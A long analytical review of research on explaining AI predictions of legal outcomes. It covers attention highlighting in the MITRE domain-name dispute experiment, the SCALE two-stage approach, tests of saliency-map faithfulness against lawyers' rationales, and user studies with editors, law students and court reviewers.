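One possible reason for this is that the network learned to predict only the overall result, but a complainant has to prove three separate things. A highlighted sentence might concern the similarity of the name to the trademark, the respondent's rights, or bad faith, and the weights don't show which. A participant thinking about bad faith could easily have been looking at a highlighted sentence about the trademark. Even if the map accurately showed what the model relied on, the participant would still have had to work out why the passage mattered.

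The paper's abstract and Ashley's commentary leave out details that affect how to interpret the result. They do not give the number of people in each condition, the number of cases they judged, their average times and scores, or the size of any difference. They also do not describe how the highlighting looked on the screen, and it is unclear what "expert" meant. The 2017 plan was to recruit non-lawyers and lawyers unfamiliar with WIPO's rules. If the team kept to it, nobody in the experiment had experience of deciding such disputes. The paper's references include questionnaires on mental workload and ease of use, so participants may also have rated the task or the software.

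The most important missing detail is whether participants saw the model's prediction. The null result would mean something different in each of three possible cases.

If the participants saw only highlighting, the experiment tested the reading aid the team described in 2017. The result would be evidence against the idea that highlighting helps people find the important facts, but it would not show whether highlighting helps them recognise a bad prediction.

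If everyone saw the prediction and only some saw the highlighting, the experiment compared predictions alone with predictions plus an explanation, which is the right comparison for testing an advice tool.

In the third possible design, one group saw a prediction with highlighting and the other saw neither. The lack of improvement would then be surprising, because a novice could have scored well by copying a model that was right 94% of the time. The highlighting might have cancelled out the benefit of the prediction, or participants might have ignored both. The lack of improvement is therefore evidence that the team used one of the other two designs, but it is weak evidence, because people who already recognised that most complainants win would have gained little from the prediction.

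The mix of cases matters for the same reason. With the natural ratio of transfers to refusals, highlighting could add at most 9 points to the score of a participant who always answered "transfer". A balanced set would leave far more room for improvement.

### How big an effect 61 people could reveal

An experiment can fail to find a benefit because there isn't one or because it had too few participants to detect it. The published summaries don't contain enough detail to tell which happened here, but some arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large a benefit must be for an experiment of this size to detect it.

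Suppose, purely for illustration, that the team split the participants into two groups of about 30, one with highlighting and one without. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The smallest difference that meets this standard, measured in standard deviations, is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of people in each group, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. With 30 people per group, the answer is 2.80 × 0.258, or about 0.7 standard deviations.

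That is a large effect. If people took ten minutes per case on average, with a standard deviation of four minutes, an effect of that size would mean that highlighting saved them nearly three minutes per case. Saving 48 seconds per case would still help an agency with thousands of claims to decide, but this experiment would have only about a 12% chance of detecting it.

Other ways of dividing the participants would have made the experiment more or less sensitive:

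| Hypothetical design | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| Three groups of 20 | 0.9 standard deviations |
| Two groups of 30 | 0.7 standard deviations |
| 60 people who each work with and without highlighting | 0.4 standard deviations |

The last design does better because it compares each person with themselves, so differences between fast and slow readers matter less. The figure is based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between a person's results in the two conditions.

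Accuracy is harder to measure than speed because each answer is simply right or wrong. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% therefore requires 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 independent judgments per group. If each person judges ten cases, their answers are not independent, since someone who misunderstands the rules will repeat the mistake. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the requirement by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With ten cases each, even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the requirement by 1.9, which raises the number of people from 125 to nearly 240 per group.

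Finding no difference in average time also wouldn't show that highlighting has no effect on speed. If two groups of 30 had the same average time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still extend about half a standard deviation in each direction. In the ten-minute example, highlighting might shorten the task by two minutes or lengthen it by two.

So the experiment is good evidence that this particular display doesn't produce a dramatic improvement, but poor evidence about whether it produces a small one. Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, later wrote that the attention approach had "proved ineffective for decision support", which is a stronger claim than a result of this size can justify. However, the participants had difficulty making sense of the highlighting, which is a reason to expect little benefit even in a larger sample.

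People may also have stopped paying attention to the highlighting. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, a 2019 experiment outside law, even good highlighting did not make online workers more accurate, and bad highlighting could make them less accurate. But when all the highlighting was useless, workers were about as fast as those who had none, or faster. The researchers suspected that these workers had learned to ignore it. If the MITRE participants did the same, the experiment would have shown no effect on average, no matter how misleading the highlighting was.

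### Predicting from legal findings instead

Branting's team responded by changing what the software shows people. In their new approach, SCALE (semi-supervised case annotation for legal explanations), a model first identifies legally meaningful features of a case and then predicts the outcome from them. The software can show users, for example, that the domain name contains the whole trademark, which supports a finding that the two are confusingly similar.

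To build the system, annotators first marked up 25 decisions from a collection of 16,024. For each sentence or clause they marked in the panels' findings, they recorded the kind of statement, the legal issue, the more specific factor involved, and whether it counted for or against the point. For example, one panel wrote that a certain use of a domain name "constitutes bad faith" under a paragraph about profiting from confusion with a trademark. The annotators labelled this as a legal finding on the issue of bad faith, involving commercial gain from confusion.

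Software then copied the labels to similar sentences in the findings of other decisions. It represented each sentence as a list of numbers and treated sentences as similar if their lists were close together. This saves a lot of work, but it can go wrong when sentences use nearly the same words to reach opposite conclusions, such as "the respondent has rights in the name" and "the respondent has no rights in the name". Recording whether a finding was positive or negative helps, if the software copies that information correctly.

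The enlarged set of labelled cases was used to train two kinds of model. One predicts which labels apply to a new case from its facts and contentions, and the other predicts the outcome from the labels. The version Branting describes has a separate model for each of 46 factual features.

The step through the findings makes this possible. A new case has no findings yet, so the software uses past findings to learn which features matter to panels and then looks for signs of those features in the parties' accounts. In a test on the full collection, phrases from the findings alone predicted the outcome with a correlation of 0.815, where 1 would be perfect. Predicting the labels from the parties' contentions is harder, because the panel has not yet decided whom to believe.

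Branting argues that an explanation helps litigants and adjudicators only if it uses concepts that have legal meaning or that refer to the facts of the case. A network's internal weights have neither property. Branting also warns that methods such as LIME, which explain a prediction after it has been made, may mislead people about its real basis.

Labels make it possible to point out what a complaint is missing, whereas a saliency map can highlight only what is on the page. Suppose a trademark owner without a lawyer drafts a complaint saying that a domain name contains the whole mark and that the respondent has no connection with it, but doesn't say why the respondent registered it. A system with a list of the required elements can point out that the complaint has no facts to support bad faith and suggest the kinds of facts that panels have accepted in the past. Branting considers explanations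 of what is missing compared with a successful claim the most useful for people deciding whether to go ahead.

The explanation still depends on the labels being correct. If the software wrongly labels a complaint as supporting a finding of bad faith, its explanation for predicting a transfer will be clear and legally sensible but wrong. The models that assign the labels rely on statistical patterns in text, as the attention network did, so explaining the software's conclusion now partly depends on explaining why it assigned those labels. A user might also trust a wrong prediction more when it comes with a correct statement of the law.

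Ashley calls SCALE a major improvement on attention-based highlighting, and finds it encouraging that such a small sample of annotated decisions was enough. (Branting and six others wrote the article in which the commentary appeared.) But Ashley questions how far the approach will carry over to other areas of law. Domain name panels write their findings in a consistent style, and many disputes involve the same issues and similar facts. Branting adds that copying labels in this way requires decisions that set out their findings or reasoning, and that many agencies do not publish such decisions.

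No test of SCALE on users has turned up. In 2020 Branting listed studies of how litigants think about their claims, and of which explanations help them most, as future work. But Branting thought it "very probable" that useful systems would need a two-stage design whatever those studies found. The project's history is a reason for more caution. Highlighting the most predictive text had also seemed likely to help, but the team's test on 61 people did not show that it did.

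### The search for a second experiment

A search found no other experiment that clearly had people predict court outcomes with and without a saliency map. Several projects came close, but most stopped after building the map.

One is a series of studies on criminal sentencing in Taiwan. In *Open the Black Box of AI* (2023), Shao, Wang and colleagues trained a model to sort drunk-driving cases into four ranges of sentence, and it chose the right range 72% of the time. They scored each word by how much it changed the model's output. Phrases about breath alcohol, high danger and repeat offending scored highly, and the researchers matched them to provisions of Taiwan's Criminal Code. That makes the maps plausible, but the researchers do not mention showing them to anyone who had to predict a sentence. The team then published a two-page conference paper, *Explainable AI for Real Legal Judgments*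 (2024), and no later user test by the team is known.

Developers also still use the MITRE team's original approach. *LegalHANOpt* (2026) combines a hierarchical attention network with automatic tuning of its settings. According to the abstract, highlighting helps users understand the model's decisions, but the results it lists all measure the model's performance.

A more promising design ties the highlighting to particular legal questions. Mumford and colleagues describe a system for fair-trial complaints to the European Court of Human Rights. A language model identifies which of a set of legal factors are present in a case, and a structured model of the law then derives the result. Attention weights link each factor to the facts behind it, so a reader can see which factor a highlighted sentence is supposed to support. Participants in the MITRE experiment seem to have lacked this information.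 Mumford and colleagues have run user studies, but it is unclear whether these compared people's predictions with and without the highlighting.

In the nearest later experiment on a legal task, from *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), people checked whether statements were consistent with non-disclosure agreements, with the help of a model's prediction and highlighting. The highlighting method, which is related to integrated gradients, multiplies each input number by its gradient at the actual text. Some participants also saw training examples that had influenced the model.

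In their written comments, some participants said they used the explanations to check their own first impression (16.4% of comments). Others complained of irrelevant or misleading material (10.1%) or found the explanations unhelpful (7.3%), and one wrote that looking at the highlighted sections "wasted a lot of time". Bad highlighting was occasionally useful, as when one participant saw that the wrong passage was highlighted and rejected the model's answer. A faithful map is supposed to expose bad predictions in this way.

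Checking a contract differs from predicting a court's decision because the answer is in the document and doesn't depend on a judge. A more recent experiment is closer to court work but further from saliency maps. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), 66 law students reviewed debt collection cases with an assistant that recommended what to do and quoted the filings in support. A language model chose the quotations as evidence that a reader could verify, so they did not measure what had driven its recommendation.

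## Expert checks: whether the highlighted text matches the model's reasons and the law's

The MITRE participants had trouble connecting the highlighted text with the issue they were judging. The map could have been inaccurate, or it could have accurately shown that the model relied on legally irrelevant text. A developer can fix an inaccurate map by changing the saliency method, but a model that relies on irrelevant text needs retraining, because a better map would only show that reliance more clearly.

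### The dispute over attention weights

The MITRE team highlighted sentences by their attention weights, and in 2019 researchers began to argue about whether such weights explain anything. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied models trained on a range of language tasks and found that some very different sets of weights led to the same predictions. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), they argued that no single set of weights can therefore be treated as the explanation for a prediction.

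The weighted sum shows one way this can happen. Suppose a complaint has three sentences with weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, so the next layer receives:

0.7h₁ + 0.1h₂ + 0.2h₃

If h₁ and h₂ are nearly identical, swapping their weights hardly changes the sum. The prediction stays the same, but the brightest colour moves from the first sentence to the second. Recurrent layers like those in the MITRE network mix information from each sentence into the next, which can make neighbouring sentences' numbers more alike.

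Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith tested attention weights by deleting words. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), removing the words with the highest weights often made little difference, while removing words with low weights sometimes ruined the prediction.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that attention can be an explanation without being the only one, just as a ruling may have two sufficient grounds. They also wanted critics to check whether the model could plausibly have had the alternative weights. That is a fair answer to the claim that attention explains nothing, but it is less reassuring for someone reading a highlighted complaint, who sees one map and can't know that another would have fitted the prediction equally well.

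*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two alternatives to raw attention that have become standard for transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each input word reaches the last layer. Relevance propagation starts with the prediction's score and divides it among the parts of each earlier layer, keeping the total constant. Some legal researchers still defend raw attention. The statute prediction paper treats the weights on sentences as a partial explanation, and checks them by removing the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the prediction changes. Checking a particular model this way is more useful than judging attention in general.

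### Testing a map against its model

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the numbers that an image-recognition network had learned with random ones and drew the saliency map again. This erased the network's learning, so a map that reflected that learning should have changed completely. Some methods passed, but others, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map as before because they were highlighting the edges of objects in the photograph. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, so later researchers have needed stricter tests.

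Two common measures are sufficiency, which is whether the highlighted words alone reproduce the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which is how far the prediction falls when those words are removed. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses both. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) also applied them to a model that predicts violations of the European Convention on Human Rights, adjusting the scores for what the model predicts from an empty input.

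For instance, suppose the model is 90% confident with the full text, 70% with only the highlighted passages, 60% with everything except those passages, and 50% with a blank page. The full text adds 40 points of confidence over the blank page. The highlighted passages alone add 20 points, so their sufficiency score is 20/40, or 0.5. Removing them from the full text lowers confidence by 30 points, so their comprehensiveness score is 30/40, or 0.75.

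They concentrated on two methods that extract passages. MaRC (masked rationale creation) gives each word a value between 0 and 1 for how much of it to keep, and adjusts the values to make this total as small as possible:

−log p(kept text) + log p(remaining text) + penalties for long or scattered passages

Here p is the model's probability for its original prediction. The other method, ISR (instance-specific rationale extraction), runs seven scoring methods on each case, including attention, integrated gradients, LIME and random scores. It keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

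| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 from the passages alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Namazov and colleagues describe the faithfulness scores as strong, but this is true only of MaRC and, on comprehensiveness, ISR. The comparison also favors these two methods, because MaRC searches for passages that do well on almost exactly the two faithfulness measures, and ISR picks passages by something close to comprehensiveness, the only measure on which it clearly beats random scores.

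Integrated gradients did no better than random scores on either measure, which casts some doubt on several of the comparisons with lawyers' rationales, because they rely on that method. Attention also did no better than random on those measures, but the model reached an F1 score of 0.73 on the passages attention picked, close to its 0.77 on full texts.

Another test removed the same proportion of words for every method and retrained the model each time, so that it could adapt to the missing words. Attention scored best, and ISR beat MaRC. Because the measures disagree so much, nobody can yet say which method identifies a legal model's reasons most faithfully.

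*JPO* (2026) uses a more natural test than deletion on a language model that predicts criminal judgments and writes out its reasoning. Lawyers edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs, so that the outcome should change, and the researchers counted how often the model's prediction changed too. In early trials, the model that wrote the training explanations had seen the correct judgment and argued backwards from it. When it was made to reason forwards from the facts instead, the predictions followed the edits much more consistently. The same edits could test a saliency map, which is wrong if changing the brightest fact never changes the prediction.

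### Cues that the law ignores

The clearest evidence of legally irrelevant cues comes from *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which examined an existing collection of about 11,000 cases. Of the roughly 7,000 used for training, 2,600 were inadmissible. The court had turned these cases away without deciding whether there was a violation, but the labels counted them all as non-violations. Namazov and colleagues later found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations were real non-violations.

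Nearly all the inadmissible cases open with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. Other judgments put this information in an earlier section that the collection leaves out, so their facts start at a higher paragraph number. A model could therefore classify many "non-violations" correctly without using any information about what happened to the applicant. When the researchers inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, the prediction flipped. When they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the score of a model trained on text that included the numbers fell from 81 to 51 out of 100.

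To find more such cues, the team trained simple decision trees to predict outcomes from words and short phrases. One of the authors, an expert on the court, then sorted the words the trees had used into legally meaningful ones and distractions. The researchers retrained the main network alongside extra components that tried to guess three things from its internal numbers: the country involved, the length of the text, and which distracting words it contained. The main network's training minimised:

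error in predicting the outcome − λ × error in guessing the distractions

The minus sign rewards the network for hiding the distractions, and λ sets how much that counts.

After retraining, the highlighting matched the expert's choices slightly better. For 50 cases in which an expert had marked the relevant paragraphs, the researchers took the same number of top-scoring paragraphs from the model and counted how many matched. When the model was given the rights the applicant had invoked, 41% of the paragraphs matched before retraining and 45% after. Random choice matched 37%, because the expert had marked a large part of each text. With standard errors of about 3 points, the original model was barely distinguishable from chance. The model's accuracy hardly changed after retraining, so it didn't depend on the distractions, but the model didn't start using the expert's paragraphs instead.

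A study of Swiss cases had similar results. Baumgartner (2022), in *From Occlusion to Transparency*, removed sentences from the facts of Federal Supreme Court cases and compared the effects on the model's predictions with legal experts' annotations. The model did poorly at distinguishing relevant sentences from irrelevant ones, and inserting a different lower court's name could change its prediction.

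### Comparing the highlighting with the court's reasons

Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights have numbered paragraphs, so software can find which facts the court refers to in its reasoning. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used these references, available for 2,770 cases, as rationales. They compared the rationales with integrated gradients and with contrastive explanations. The contrastive method hides each paragraph and measures how far this shifts the model's prediction between two outcomes, such as violation and no violation.

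The correlations were between 0.003 and 0.094 in size, where 0 means no relationship, and some were negative. Random scores produced correlations of up to 0.045. The largest correlation that was clearly not due to chance was 0.088, for contrastive explanations of cases with a violation. Even a good map would match imperfectly, because a court may cite a paragraph only as background, but these correlations show almost no match.

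In one custody case, the court rejected the applicant's fair-trial claim, and the model predicted this correctly. The top paragraph in the contrastive explanation described the applicant's failure to submit required documents, which supports the rejection. The second described someone else's refusal to cooperate with supervised visits, which weighs against it. The top paragraph under integrated gradients described the child being pleased to see the applicant. All three passages look relevant to the dispute, but a reader couldn't work out from them what the model had predicted.

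Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested whether the model used legal concepts. Their method, concept erasure, looks for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that lets a simple classifier detect a concept, such as a factor in fair-trial cases. It then removes the pattern so that the classifier can no longer detect the concept. If the model relied on the concept, its predictions should get worse.

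They tried erasing 27 concepts and found no significant loss in performance. Erasing any of the 20 fair-trial factors left the F1 score for rejected claims between 0.37 and 0.43 on the test cases, compared with 0.39 before. The largest drop they report is 0.26, apparently from 0.39 to 0.13 on rejected claims after they erased certain types of legal argument. They call this drop insignificant, but it would be serious if it were real. The model was also weakest on rejected claims and correctly identified only 87 of 842 in the main test.

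The simple classifier could hardly detect many of the concepts even before they were erased, so erasing them removed very little. This still fits the researchers' conclusion that the model doesn't reason as a lawyer would, because a model can't make much use of a concept it never learned. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) similarly found that models predicted outcomes reasonably well but used precedent differently from human judges.

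### Experts also disagree with each other

A model's poor match with one lawyer's rationale counts less against the model if another lawyer would also match that rationale poorly. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two experts in human rights law to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The experts knew which rights the applicants had invoked but had to predict the outcome themselves. For each of 76 pairs of a case and a right, they highlighted the words that supported their prediction.

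The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words on which the experts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because both experts leave most of the text unmarked, and words that neither marks count as agreement. Kappa is 1 when the experts agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

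The average kappa was 0.24. The cases were about 2,760 words long, and the experts marked an average of 485 and 373 words. With those word counts, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that two people had marked only about 150 of the same words.

Some of the disagreement came from the task. Agreement averaged 0.15 on the right to a fair trial, which has many parts, and 0.26 on other rights. The experts said they needed to know which part the applicant had relied on. They also agreed less on longer accounts of the facts. Xu and colleagues report that the experts' highlighting matched better when they predicted different outcomes, perhaps because they picked the same facts and read them differently. (The paper's description of how it coded the predictions implies the opposite, so this finding is shaky.)

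The text that integrated gradients highlighted for six models matched the experts' highlighting with a kappa of only 0.09 to 0.12. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.24, but the models' scores were still lower. The models that also read the text of the Convention predicted outcomes better than the others, yet their highlighting matched the experts' no better. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models "might be right for the wrong reasons". The saliency method could also explain the low agreement, since integrated gradients did no better than random scores in the test by Namazov and colleagues.

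Even high agreement between experts would not establish whether the highlighted text matches the model's reasons and the law's. Two lawyers can mark the same sentence for different reasons, and the highlighting does not show those reasons.

### An audit of language models

Most of these comparisons used versions of BERT, a 2018 network that takes in only about 500 words or word pieces at a time. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited four newer language models, though these are also small by current standards. Two senior lawyers picked ten phrases from each case, and software hid them in every possible combination, making 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the text. The researchers then worked out which combinations of phrases accounted for the model's scores.

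For two phrases A and B, the effect of having both together is:

v(A and B) − v(A alone) − v(B alone) + v(neither)

Here v is the model's score for the judgment. The method also allows "or" patterns, in which either phrase is enough, such as "offered to sell" and "asked for $5,000" in the invented domain name dispute.

A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers marked phrases as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases included descriptions of what someone other than the defendant did. The researchers counted an "and" pattern as reliable if it contained a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. In tests on 100 cases from each of five collections, more than half of the patterns' combined effect came from unreliable ones, even though the models' answers looked correct.

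In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe, bit him and injured him slightly, and then Bob hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM, a model trained on legal text, correctly gave "assault" as the judgment for Andy, but only 41.5% of the effect came from reliable patterns. The mention of Bob's shovel raised the score for Andy's assault by 0.93, and the mention of the death lowered it by 1.04.

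Those two effects nearly cancel out, but Chen and colleagues' measure ignores their signs and counts both in full. They found that more than 60% of the effects cancelled out, so the share of unreliable patterns overstates how much those patterns changed the final answers. A model can still give an unreliable answer when the share of reliable patterns is high. In a robbery case, reliable patterns made up over 80% of the effect, yet changing the victim's occupation from judge to volunteer changed SaulLM's answer from "robbery" to "not mentioned".

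### What lawyers make of the extracted passages

Namazov and colleagues also asked lawyers to judge the passages that MaRC and ISR had extracted. Four legal experts developed the rating guidelines by working through twelve pilot decisions. For the main test, a lawyer, Expert A, read the facts of ten cases, five about fair trials and five about private and family life. Expert A knew that the court had found a violation in each case, and marked the passages that supported that finding. Expert B then rated the passages from MaRC, ISR and Expert A for whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred.

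The passages from ISR failed both checks in nine of the ten cases, and those from MaRC in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long stretches of text, but fewer words in total than MaRC.

ISR's full list of passages for *Malayevy v. Russia* has 25 fragments, 14 of which contain a paragraph number, as in "000 . 8 . on 28". Santosh and colleagues had found that an earlier model used paragraph numbers to predict outcomes. ISR may have correctly shown that this model uses them too, or it may have produced noise, but Expert B's verdict would be the same in both cases.

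These verdicts come from one person, but probably not an unusually harsh rater. In a training round on an earlier version of the study, the four guideline experts rated passages one at a time and found that only 13 of 159 from MaRC and 8 of 170 from ISR supported a violation. Their agreement was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Lawyers seem to find it easier to agree that a fragment is useless than to agree on which passages matter.

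However, the test was harsher than ordinary highlighting because Expert B saw the passages without the surrounding text, while the reader of a saliency map can see the rest of the sentence. The software's passages were also entirely in lower case, with odd spacing around the punctuation, so Expert B could probably tell them apart from a lawyer's.

Lawyers have also rated more familiar saliency methods. In *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective* (Górski and Ramakrishna, 2021), legal professionals judged the accuracy of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explanations for a model that classified legal text. Grad-CAM is a gradient-based method first developed for images. For *Vichara* (2026), three practising advocates rated language models' written explanations of predicted Indian appeal outcomes for clarity, usefulness and how well they linked together. These ratings measure plausibility,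 so they can be high even when the prediction is wrong.

None of these studies had people decide a case with the help of highlighting. Xu and colleagues' experts predicted outcomes, but they did the highlighting themselves. Expert B was asked whether the passages were enough to infer a violation, but already knew from the instructions that there was one. So a poor match with lawyers' reasons doesn't establish that a map would make people's predictions worse. A faithful map full of highlighted paragraph numbers might even help a careful lawyer by showing that the model's prediction shouldn't be trusted.

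## Experiments on legal reading: highlighted complaints and quoted evidence

Much legal work consists of finding things in documents. AI help that marks or quotes the text has worked better for this than highlighting did in the MITRE experiment on domain name disputes. Researchers have tested it with editors, law students, judges and lay readers. Most of them checked a summary, answered questions about a document or judged whether a filing met the rules, rather than predicting who would win.

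### Two editors checking summaries

At Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, a team of editors trained as lawyers summarises the allegations in new lawsuits. A model now drafts the summaries, and the editors check and correct them. In a blind test, editors rated about 75% of the model's drafts as publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of summaries that other editors had written. Checking a draft was slow because the editor had to go through the whole complaint, which could be 10 to 100 pages long, without knowing where the draft's statements came from.

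Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, tried two kinds of highlighting to show them. One used attention weights. The model writes its summary one word at a time, and for each word it gives every word of the complaint a weight. The researchers averaged these weights over the whole summary:

aₛ = (1/T) Σₜ Aₜₛ

Here Aₜₛ is the weight on word s of the complaint when the model wrote word t of the summary, and T is the number of words in the summary. They smoothed the averages over five neighbouring words, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 in each document, and showed higher scores in darker blue. This type of network can copy words from the complaint and uses its attention weights to choose them, so the weights are more closely connected to its output than those in the MITRE network were.

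The other kind of highlighting was based on text overlap, not on the model's workings. Software highlighted, in a single shade, the sentence or sentences in the complaint that shared the most two-word phrases with the finished summary.

Only two editors took part, each with more than ten years' experience. Each checked 11 cases with attention highlighting and 11 without, and the median time per case was 83 seconds with highlighting and 148 without. The difference between the medians is 44%, but when the researchers compared times case by case, the median saving was 37%. Three weeks later, the same editors tried the text-overlap highlighting on new cases, and the median time was about the same with it (118 seconds) as without it (120 seconds).

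One editor's median time without highlighting fell from 132 seconds in the first round to 72 seconds in the second, about the same as that editor's 73 seconds with attention highlighting. Practice or easier cases could therefore change the times as much as the highlighting did. Norkute and colleagues also didn't measure the quality of the corrected summaries, so it is unknown whether the faster checks were equally thorough.

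Both editors agreed that they trusted the model's summaries when they had attention highlighting, and both were neutral when they had the text-overlap kind. The reasons they gave are not entirely reassuring. The shading gave one the impression that the system had looked at the whole case, which "even if it got it wrong made me trust it more". An editor who saw no injuries among the highlighted words felt confident that the complaint didn't mention any. But the model read only the first 4,800 words of each document, and the software gave every later word a score of zero. An injury on a late page would have stayed white however important it was. (Allegations usually come early in a complaint, so the editor may well have been right.)

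The highlighted passages also helped the editor catch at least one mistake, in a draft that described an insurance dispute as a car accident case.

### 206 law students, counted once

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested the same attention highlighting on a much larger group, 206 students from nine US law schools. The students read three complaints and answered questions about them. The researchers randomly gave each student a one-sentence AI summary, the highlighting, both, or neither. Students could see the questions as they read and had no time limit. Most questions were multiple-choice and had a clear answer in the text, such as the state in which a debt collector had an address for service.

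Students without AI help took 1,338 seconds on average, and students with highlighting alone took 941, a saving of 30%. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. The summary alone saved no time. Students who had both highlighting and the summary were faster than those with no help but slower than those with highlighting alone, which Nielsen and colleagues interpret as a sign that too much assistance can reduce the benefit. The evidence that adding the summary slowed students down is weak, because the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

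The 30% reduction in time is better supported, but it isn't certain either. The researchers registered their plans in advance without predicting a result, and chose the comparisons of time afterwards. Four groups make six possible pairs, and a standard correction for testing all six would raise the p-value for the main comparison from 0.01 to about 0.06 on one of the two tests they used. Their test for equal accuracy was designed to rule out differences of half a standard deviation (about 7 percentage points here) or more, so it could have missed a loss of 3 points.

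The researchers also used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had both rated ready to publish, a standard that 58 of 100 complaints met. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when the model has misread the document. Two of the four authors worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the model, although the university paid for the experiment under a contract that guaranteed academic freedom.

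The team had already published a shorter paper about how the students read, *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023). It reports on the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence about highlighting. Both describe 206 students from nine law schools who took part between January and April 2022, and the later paper confirms that the participants were the same.

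The 2023 paper compares students who had the summary with students who had both the summary and the highlighting. Once a second, the website recorded which lines of the complaint were on the student's screen. The two groups spent similar shares of their time on each part of the document, and those shares did not closely match the highlighting in either group. In one of the three complaints, students with highlighting moved through the text at a more even pace.

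Nielsen and colleagues take this as a sign that highlighting need not draw lawyers away from the rest of a document. The scrolling record only partly supports this, because it shows which part of the complaint was on screen but not which words the student read. A student who read only the blue words on every screen could produce the same pattern as one who read everything. The comparison also leaves out the students who had highlighting alone, who were the fastest.

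It is unclear why highlighting saved time. Students with highlighting were no more accurate on the questions whose answers it covered, which Nielsen and colleagues treat as evidence against the idea that it saved time by pointing to the answers. However, they also suggest that students could tell when they had found the right passage and kept looking until they did, in which case highlighting an answer would make them faster rather than more accurate. The website recorded when students answered each question, so the researchers could check whether students answered sooner when the answer was highlighted.

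### Quoting the filings to a court

A court gives a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases, many from companies that buy old debts cheaply and sue to collect them. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

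Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 such cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, such as a claim filed too late. They also found that 10% had errors that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. An earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, audited 100 cases and reported 4%, 4% and 37% for the same categories. In both versions, three law students independently checked each case against written guidelines, and the majority view counted as correct.

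The team then built a "Default Assistant" to help with the checking. Software turns the scanned filings, about 55 pages per case, into text. For each requirement, it retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant, and the language model GPT-4.1 picks out the sentences and tables needed to decide whether the requirement is met. The software then searches for each quotation in the original filing, replaces the model's version with the original wording, and discards any quotation it can't find. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes a short explanation with links to the quotations. Clicking a link opens the page of the filing with the quoted passage highlighted.

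A model that writes its answer first and looks for support afterwards may attach a citation that doesn't fit. Here the model has to work from quotations that the software has already found in the file, so it can't show the user one that isn't there. It can still choose the wrong quotation or misinterpret what it quotes.

To test the assistant, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. The students had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met each of seven requirements. Those with the assistant were right about 94% of the time, compared with about 88% for those without it. The headline figure of 6.0% higher accuracy is the relative gain; the earlier version reported 5.6%. Students with the assistant also took 25.9% less time, or about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The statistical tests compared 204 pairs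 of case reviews rather than 66 people, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are.

| Requirement | Accuracy without the assistant | Accuracy with it | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
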